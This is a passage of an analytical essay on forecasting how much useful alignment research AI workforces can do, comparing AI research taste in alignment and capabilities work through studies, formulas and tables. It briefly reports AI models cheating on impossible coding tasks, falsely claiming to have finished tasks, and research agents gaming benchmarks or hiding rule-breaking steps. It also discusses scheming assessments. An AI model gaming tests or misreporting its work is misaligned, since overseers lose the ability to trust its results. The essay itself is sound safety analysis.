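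Most fields can recover from a bad judgment. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. In capabilities research, as Carlsmith says, a mistake may ruin a training run, and the company tries again. A company that deploys a dangerous AI because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get another try. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI has to make these judgments well the first time.

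Human researchers make mistakes in safety assessments too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. If developers train an AI on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, and the errors that remain are the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. AI can also produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, and in the long run it may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

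Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI models work, and there is a one-in-five chance that the assumption is false and the papers therefore show nothing. The probability of scheming is then about 10%, even if the papers contain no other errors.

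There is some evidence that AI models think alike when they do research. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and asked each model, working alone and as a team, to propose five small follow-up experiments. One paper presented a faster way to generate text and argued that the method was correct. The four larger models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all listed the same check of that argument first, both alone and as teams. This suggests that a company can't get independent evidence just by using another company's model. But this is a single case, and human researchers might well have chosen the same check, so it doesn't show that AI is less diverse than people.

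AI 2027's estimate included a penalty for copies that share blind spots, but the penalty covers only lost productivity. The ten papers do further harm by making the company more confident than it should be.

### When more research makes things worse

Research that leads to a bad decision can be worse than no research. Suppose that a correct safety assessment is worth 1 unit because it lets a company use a safe AI, while an assessment that wrongly clears a dangerous AI does 100 units of harm. If 3% of the assessments that clear an AI are wrong, their average value is 0.97 − 3, or about −2 units. If the company acted on all of them, ten times as many assessments of the same quality would do ten times the harm.

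A taste multiplier of 0 or more cannot represent the harm done by misleading research, because even a multiplier of 0 only means that the AI adds nothing. A forecaster who multiplies throughput by taste will therefore always conclude that extra labor is harmless at worst. To avoid this, the forecaster has to estimate the expected harm separately and subtract it.

The amount of harm depends on whether anyone relies on the research. The two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues sent to the original authors did no damage, because the authors saw that they were bad. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are easy to catch. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. People noticed because they knew the tasks were impossible.

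Tests that people set up in advance also make errors easier to catch. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the full paper on the agents that reduced ten kinds of bad behavior. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and found cheating in 2.4%, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers had chosen problems with public benchmarks partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and they don't claim that the same safeguards would work on research that people have to judge by reading it.

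For that kind of research, Carlsmith suggests also evaluating the process that produced it. If people can grade problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train an AI on the easiest level and see whether its skill carries over to the second, which gives some evidence about the third. They can also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether reviewers find more of them with AI help. Carlsmith thinks AI that is good at empirical alignment research could run huge numbers of such tests, and so help people automate the conceptual part. The aim would be to match the best human researchers, which is easier than checking the work of a superintelligence.

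Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. An AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns only the aspects of honesty that those tests measure, and people can't confirm that a skill carried over to a task they can't grade. Another common proposal is to break a large question into smaller ones, but people must then combine answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

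The argument from missing feedback is convincing for the final decision about a very capable AI. It applies much less to ordinary experiments on current models, where researchers can usually repeat an experiment and correct the result. It also doesn't quite support a taste lag, because an AI could choose alignment experiments as well as the best human researcher and still be one of a thousand copies that share the same false assumption.

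### Turning vague concerns into precise questions

Before anyone can run an experiment, someone has to turn a concern into a question that an experiment can answer. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this the main bottleneck in alignment research. He sorts the work into four categories:

| Category | Example from alignment research | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
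|---|---|---|
| A. Carrying out a specified task | Running an existing set of tests on a new model | Almost complete automation within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within a field | Designing a new test for flattery | Steady progress, with week-long empirical tasks feasible by mid-2027 |
| C. Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI help, and no sudden change within 18 months |
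| D. Conceptual and strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing | The last category that AI will automate |

In category C, an AI can easily suggest twenty definitions, but somebody has to recognize which one captures the original concern. For example, when alignment researchers talk about a model's "persona", they could mean a state that the model keeps returning to, a hidden variable that explains its behavior, or a cluster in its internal activity. A team that picks the wrong definition can run excellent experiments and learn little about the risk it was worried about. Africa reports that the leaders of three of the five research programs he considered said they hadn't yet found the right precise questions.

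His forecasts rely mostly on conversations with researchers, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin. He also expected mathematical and theoretical work to follow empirical work by 6 to 12 months. AI's progress in mathematics since then makes that estimate look too cautious. But proving a theorem about a definition differs from choosing the definition, so fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that category C will advance as quickly.

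AI is also weak in categories C and D outside alignment. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The fields may differ mainly in how much of each kind of work they need. A team that worries about deception may spend months looking for a precise question, which a team that wants cheaper training already has.

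If a smaller share of problems is precise in alignment than in capabilities, that alone can produce a gap in taste. Suppose an AI's taste multiplier is 2 on precise problems and 0.5 on vague ones, in both fields. If precise problems make up 80% of capabilities research but only 40% of alignment research, its average multiplier is 1.7 in capabilities and 1.1 in alignment. In this invented example, alignment taste is about a third lower overall, even though the AI has no particular weakness in alignment. The gap would shrink as people, or better AI, made more alignment problems precise. Africa thinks a tool that quickly derived testable predictions from a proposed definition would help most.

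### Whether general ability carries over

The main reason to expect little or no lag is that much of research taste may come from general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. If so, its rapid growth would be a by-product of models getting better overall. A model that has learned to control for chance and change one thing at a time should be able to do so in alignment experiments too.

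Skill at spotting flawed experiments seems fairly general. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. A model succeeded on a pair only if it picked the sounder version in both presentation orders. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, while random guessing would succeed on 25%. Ebadian and colleagues found that leading models often preferred a flawed design that looked more specific or conventional. They estimate that about 14% of the pairs are invalid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

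Yet the same model did about as well as guessing in TASTE. Recognizing a sound experiment seems to be easier for AI than recognizing a project worth months of work. Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences did not reliably fix this. Baig and colleagues found that the models often derived crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. So general ability seems to improve the design of alignment experiments more than the choice of projects, though the same may be true in capabilities research.

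Kwa made a related argument for optimism in an online discussion. He said that AI was getting better at research skills such as programming and mathematics faster than it was becoming misaligned or able to sabotage work covertly. If so, companies may get a lot of useful alignment work from AI before they have to worry much about it deliberately deceiving them. But he was unsure about research taste, because the benchmarks for it weren't very good at the time, and he said he would change his mind if taste stagnated while misalignment got worse. His argument is about whether people can trust AI researchers, and a completely trustworthy AI could still have poor taste in alignment problems.

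### A lower level or slower growth

AI's alignment taste can fall behind through a level gap, where it is lower but grows at the same rate, or a growth gap, where it also grows more slowly. The example in the first section had a level gap, because taste doubled every six months in both fields and stayed half as high in alignment. If alignment taste took a year to double instead, it would be only a quarter as high as taste in the other field after a year, and the ratio would keep falling. To convert the gap into months of lag, a forecaster therefore has to know which kind it is.

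The TasteVal runs with a hidden score help to separate a gap in level from a gap in growth. Hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers of both models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, which suggests a level gap. But the multiplier grew at least as fast when the score was hidden. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, it rose about 9.5-fold, compared with 8-fold when the models could see the score.

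The evidence covers only two models and four tasks. Opus 5.0 may have kept anything from 19% to 104% of its multiplier when the score was hidden, and Opus 4.5 from 13% to 110%, so much slower growth is also consistent with the data. The tasks were mostly capabilities problems, and each still had a real score even when it was hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn also took care not to make the instructions so vague that success would depend on luck. Researchers who study whether an AI is hiding its intentions don't have these advantages.

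Results on TASTE weakly suggest a growth gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, slightly more than the much newer and more capable Opus 5, while the multiplier on TasteVal rose about tenfold between GPT-5 and Opus 5. However, nearly every model scores close to chance on TASTE, so the benchmark can't show much growth until models get clearly above that level.

So far, there is better evidence for a level gap than for a growth gap. That could change if companies begin to train directly for research taste. They would probably start with experiments that have measurable results, and taste in capabilities research would then grow faster than taste in the vaguer parts of alignment. Training on expert feedback could offset this, but only if companies collected enough of it.

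### What to expect from each kind of alignment work

The likely gap differs even within a single field such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Africa puts training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, in category A. Working out what a feature represents belongs in category B. Researchers can test their interpretation by altering the feature and watching whether the model's behavior changes as predicted, so an AI can get useful feedback on this work. But neither TasteVal nor TASTE measures taste in interpretability separately, and the estimate for it in this table relies on Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences:

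| Type of alignment work | Expected gap compared with capabilities research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures that have a score | Little or none | The agents of Chen and colleagues beat researchers' untested ideas on all seven problems compared. |
| Interpretability | Probably a small level gap | Experiments can check many interpretations, but there is no direct measurement of taste. |
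| Evaluation design | A level gap, perhaps about twofold, with no clear sign of slower growth | Models lost about half their multiplier when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. Opus 5 usually spots a flawed experiment, according to Ebadian and colleagues. |
| Conceptual work, including the choice of problems | The largest level gap, possibly with slower growth and some research of negative value | Even the best model predicted researchers' preferences less well than other researchers did in TASTE, though the proposals were for empirical projects. The rest is argument, mainly from Africa and from Bowkis and colleagues. |

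## Calculating quality-adjusted alignment labor

Quality-adjusted alignment labor is the alignment research that an AI workforce does during some period, stated in months of work by a human team of baseline taste. A forecaster can calculate it in seven steps:

1. Fix the window, and choose the human team that serves as the baseline.
2. Estimate experiment throughput in alignment research as a multiple of that team's.
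3. Estimate AI's taste in capabilities research at the start of the window, and how quickly it doubles.
4. Delay that path by the taste lag to get AI's taste in alignment research.
5. Decide which experiments people will select and which ones AI will.
6. Multiply throughput by taste for each month and add up the months.
7. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs.

The likely gap in taste differs between kinds of alignment work, so it is better to calculate quality-adjusted labor separately for, say, interpretability and conceptual work. The totals should stay separate too, since extra interpretability experiments can't make up for a shortage of good safety cases.

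### The window and the baseline

The window starts when AI can do useful alignment research and ends when the company, or a rival, has AI that people can no longer manage safely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models such a period using the AI Futures Project's estimates. The project expects 18 months of full-speed development between an Automated Coder and AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan adds that year to the 18 months, so the company has at most 30 months for development and safety research together.

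Some actual commitments involve far less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. If the model spent those days on alignment research, with five times a human team's throughput and half the team's taste, it would do 35 days of the team's work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models after rapid self-improvement began, so the waits would total 84 days.

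The baseline team needs a definite size and level of taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their progress multiplier relative to the staff they project the company would have had without AI automation, which may differ from the staff it actually has. A forecaster should fix the baseline team similarly. Otherwise, if the company stopped hiring because AI did more of the work, the same amount of AI research would equal more team-months simply because the team was smaller.

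### Throughput

Extra copies raise throughput by much less than their number suggests. In AI 2027, 900 times as much labor multiplies progress by only 21.

Alignment researchers may also get only a small share of the company's compute. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed gives half of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. A forecaster who estimated throughput from all of the company's research compute would assume that safety researchers have about eleven times as much compute as they do.

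### From a gap in taste to a lag

Suppose that AI's taste multiplier in alignment is always half of its multiplier in capabilities research, and that both double every six months. Alignment taste needs one more doubling to reach the present level of capabilities taste, so it gets there six months later. A fourfold gap takes two doublings, or a year. In general:

taste lag = doubling time × log₂(gap)

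The gap here is the capabilities multiplier divided by the alignment multiplier at the same time. If taste doubles every 3 months, as TasteVal's compute multiplier has since December 2025, a twofold gap means a 3-month lag. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months, it means a 14-month lag.

A forecaster who tries several doubling times therefore has to decide whether to hold the gap or the lag constant. A six-month lag corresponds to a fourfold gap at the fast rate but only a 1.35-fold gap at the slow one. Nearly all the evidence is about gaps, so it usually makes more sense to hold the gap constant and let the lag change.

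The formula also requires a comparison between two fields, but Baig and colleagues tested AI's judgment only on alignment proposals. In the earlier conversion of their results, a judge with Claude Fable 5's accuracy gets 60% less value than a researcher when choosing from 100 ideas, a 2.5-fold gap. Putting 2.5 into the formula gives the time until AI matches people at this task, 4 months at the fast rate and about 18 at the slow one. It does not give the lag between the two fields, which could be shorter or longer. Scores on TASTE have hardly risen with newer models, so even the slow rate may be too fast for this kind of judgment.

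With a growth gap, the lag between taste in alignment and taste in capabilities grows over time. If AI's taste multiplier starts at 0.5 in both fields but doubles every 6 months in capabilities and every 12 in alignment, it reaches 1 six months later in alignment than in capabilities, and 2 a year later.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and not a forecast. The window is 12 months, and the company runs five times as many alignment experiments as the human team would. AI's taste in capabilities research starts at 0.5 and doubles every six months, so it passes the team's taste of 1 halfway through the year and reaches 2 at the end. AI selects every experiment. The table compares a case with no lag with one in which alignment taste lags by six months:

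| Months | AI taste, no lag | Labor in team-months, no lag | AI taste, 6-month lag | Labor in team-months, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 9.0 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 4.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 12.7 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 6.3 |
| 7 to 9 | 1.00 to 1.41 | 17.9 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 9.0 |
| 10 to 12 | 1.41 to 2.00 | 25.4 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Whole year | | 65 | | 32 |

Without a lag, the AI workforce does more than five years of the team's work in one year. The six-month lag halves this, because it equals one doubling time.

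If throughput is constant and taste grows steadily, one formula replaces the month-by-month sum:

labor = throughput × starting taste × (doubling time / ln 2) × (2^(window / doubling time) − 1)

The starting taste is AI's taste in alignment, which is 0.5 without the lag and 0.25 with it. In the example without a lag, the formula gives 5 × 0.5 × 8.66 × 3, or about 65.

The end of the window adds much more research than the beginning. Without a lag, the first month adds 2.7 team-months and the last adds 9.4. A thirteenth month would add 10.6. A company that can delay a dangerous step by only a few weeks therefore gets the most research from a delay at the end of the window, which is also when its AI is most capable and hardest to supervise.

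### Who selects the experiments

People can limit the effect of a lag by choosing experiments themselves until AI's taste passes theirs. How much this helps depends on how many experiments they have time to choose. In this table, one unit is the throughput of the human team, so the company has five units in total, and the people who choose have a taste multiplier of 1:

| What people select while their taste is better | Team-months, no lag | Team-months, 6-month lag | Lost to the lag |
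|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 of the 5 units | 68 | 43 | 36% |
| All 5 units | 73 | 60 | 18% |

When people can direct everything, taste never falls below 1, so AI's early mistakes in choosing experiments cause no loss. The lag only removes the extra value that AI would have added after its taste passed people's in the middle of the year, about 13 team-months. When people can direct only two units, AI directs the other three with half the taste it would have had without the lag, and it never gets good enough to improve on the people's two units. The loss grows to about 25 team-months.

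People's time for choosing experiments is worth about three times as much if alignment taste lags. Each unit that people take over from AI then adds 5.5 team-months over the year. Without the lag, each unit adds only 1.7, because AI soon chooses experiments better than people do.

Few studies measure how many units people can direct, but TasteVal gives a rough idea. Jaffe and Sherburn report that their experts worked a median of 67 hours on a run with 40 hours of computing on one chip. At that rate, someone with a 40-hour week could keep a single chip busy for about 24 of the week's 168 hours. Bigger experiments need fewer decisions per hour of computing, so researchers at an AI company could direct far more chips than this. But if AI coders prepare each experiment almost instantly, decisions come up more often and people can make a smaller share of them.

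People could guide more of the work by choosing only its general direction. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and research directions while AI does fairly open-ended work within them. Later, AI proposes the directions too, and people act more like a funding body that evaluates results and allocates resources. Even in the early stage, AI makes many small choices that affect what an experiment can show, such as which bad behaviors to look for and how to build the test environment. Those choices reflect the AI's taste, so a forecaster shouldn't count a project as human-directed just because a person picked its topic.

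For alignment problems with a score, the forecaster should let AI select everything and use little or no lag, because a researcher's starting idea didn't help Anthropic's agents on such problems.

The table also assumes that the people who choose have only baseline taste, but a company would presumably ask its best researchers to choose. If they had 3.25 times the median researcher's taste, the figure from the AI 2027 survey about capabilities research, putting two units under their direction would raise the lagged total from 43 to 97 team-months, which is a larger gain than removing the lag would give.

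### If the company stops building more capable AI

In the worked example, AI's taste grows fourfold during the year, so the company must be developing more capable AI at the same time. A company that stops capabilities research to work on alignment gives up most of this growth. If AI's alignment taste stayed at 0.5 for the whole year, an AI workforce that chose its own experiments would do 30 team-months of work instead of 65, or 15 if taste stayed at 0.25. If people directed two of the five units, these totals would rise to 42 and 33.

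Stopping also frees computing power. Under one rule Gan considers, the company moves all its compute for capabilities research to safety research, whose share rises from 5% to 55%. The size of the benefit is unclear. The six safety researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland polled expected to work 1.18 times as fast with ten times more compute, while the throughput formula in the AI Futures Model gives 2.6. By these figures, the 30 team-months would become between 35 and 78, so the company could get more or less alignment work than if it had continued.

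The timing of a pause also matters. If the company waited six months before stopping, AI's taste would have doubled, and the year of alignment research would be worth twice as much. In Gan's model, safety research done later may be more productive, but until then the company operates and improves its AI with less protection. The policy Gan studies most closely puts the pause at the beginning, when AI's taste would be lowest.

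### Lighter compute needs

Alignment research may need less compute than capabilities research, which would raise its throughput and make up for some of the lag. AI 2027's compute adjustment, which gives a rough estimate of this effect, assumes that researchers at the frontier would keep 40% of their pace after losing 90% of their compute. The safety researchers' median answer was 60%. For an AI that works 30 times as fast as people on the same chips, throughput would be 7.7 using the 40% figure and 14 using the 60% figure.

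Alignment research would then have about 1.8 times the throughput of capabilities research. AI's taste could be 1.8 times lower in alignment than in capabilities, and alignment would still get as much quality-adjusted labor. If taste doubles every six months, this makes up for a lag of about five months. The advantage grows with the AI's speed, from 1.5-fold for AI researchers 10 times as fast as people to 2.25-fold for those 100 times as fast.

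This is a reason to doubt that a lag in taste must leave alignment research behind, but the evidence is thin. The 0.6 comes from six people whose answers ranged from 0.2 to 1, and the 0.4 is a guess. Theory and other conceptual work need the least compute, but they are also where AI's taste probably lags most. An alignment experiment on a frontier model can need as much compute as a capabilities experiment, in which case alignment has no advantage. The offset is most plausible for experiments on small models, which need little compute and still give AI quick feedback.

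### Common errors

A forecaster who takes throughput from a progress multiplier can easily count taste twice. AI 2027's multiplier of 25 already includes the AI's excellent taste, so adjusting it for taste again makes the total too high. For an AI with poor taste, the total comes out too low. If a company measures how much its present AI speeds up research, the AI's poor choices have already lowered the result, and multiplying by 0.5 for taste lowers it again. AI 2027's figure of 21 for speed and numbers is a safer starting point because it leaves out most of the effect of taste.

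Mixing human baselines makes the total wrong by a factor of about three. Suppose the 0.5 in the worked example were relative to the best researchers, but the team had median taste. If the best researchers' taste is 3.25 times the median, the starting taste should have been about 1.6, and the total without a lag would be 211 team-months instead of 65. The reverse mistake makes the total 3.25 times too high.

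Saving compute by some factor does not necessarily raise research output by the same factor. If a compute multiplier is worth only as much as extra hardware, Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal raises research effort about 1.7-fold. For an AI below human level, the same correction raises a multiplier of 0.5 to 0.64.

In the worked example, this correction also lengthens the doubling time from 6 months to about 9. Without a lag, the higher starting point and slower growth almost cancel out, so the total falls only from 65 to 62. But with the lag, the total rises from 32 to 40, because the gap between the two fields shrinks along with the multipliers. Treating compute savings as output therefore exaggerates how much the lag reduces the total.

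The growth rate is uncertain. If taste doubled every 3 months, the total without a lag would be 162 instead of 65. The data behind this rate cover less than a year, and Jaffe and Sherburn's interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months implies totals from about 810 down to 77. The date when growth sped up is also uncertain, since only 48% of their resampled results put it at the release of GPT-5.2. Extrapolating such a short, fast trend will probably make the total too high, but extrapolating the previous trend in December 2025 would have made it too low.

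Leaving out review makes the total too high. Suppose that the human team can check five team-months of AI research each month if it works on nothing else. Without a lag, the AI workforce produces more than this in the second half of the year. By the end of the year, the team has checked 52 team-months of research and has a backlog of 13. With the lag, AI produces only 32 team-months, and the team can check them all. The lag then reduces usable research by 37% instead of 50%. But a team that spends all its time checking results has no time left to choose experiments, so the forecaster shouldn't assume that people do both.

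The forecaster also has to subtract the harm from misleading results. If 5% of results contain errors nobody notices, and each flawed result does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the net value is 0.95 − 0.20, or 75% of what it would be without errors. That reduces 65 team-months to 49. If each flawed result does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the net value is zero.

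If AI copies share their mistakes, this average is misleading, because the company might instead have a 5% chance that nearly all its research is wrong. It would be better to report each case's total and probability.

### How much labor is enough

A total in team-months doesn't show whether the company has done enough alignment research, but Gan's scenario gives one way to judge this. Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so the company has to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan estimates that each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety research. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as this estimate assumes, the company can't meet its risk limit by its 30-month deadline.

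Taste is part of that productivity. If the estimate assumes that AI is as good at choosing alignment experiments as capabilities experiments, a twofold gap between the two would reduce productivity to 0.5, below the minimum. But Gan fitted the estimate to the AI Futures Project's judgments, which may already allow for some weakness in alignment taste. The scenario mainly shows that there may be little room for alignment taste to lag behind capabilities taste.

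The forecasters don't think a slowdown of a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even if AI accelerates safety research. A result such as 65 team-months is therefore more useful for comparing plans than for deciding that one is safe.

### Which inputs matter most

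The final table changes one input at a time and, unless noted, keeps the others as they are in the worked example, with AI selecting everything and no lag. The window ranges from the low end of the estimated lead over a rival to the full length of the takeoff. The throughput range comes from the lowest and highest answers in the safety researchers' poll, for an AI that works 30 times as fast as people. Some inputs rank high mainly because forecasters know so little about them.

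| Input | Range | Labor in team-months | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an unnoticed error, if 5% of results contain one | 19 to 0 times the value of a correct result | 0 to 62 | No limit |
| Length of the window | 4 to 18 months | 13 to 151 | 12 |
| Throughput | 2.8 to 30 | 36 to 390 | 11 |
| Doubling time of taste | 14 to 3 months | 41 to 162 | 4 |
| Taste lag | 12 to 0 months | 16 to 65 | 4 |
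| Human baseline behind the starting taste of 0.5 | Median to best researcher | 65 to 211 | 3.25 |
| Share of experiments that people can select, with a 6-month lag | None to all | 32 to 60 | 1.8 |
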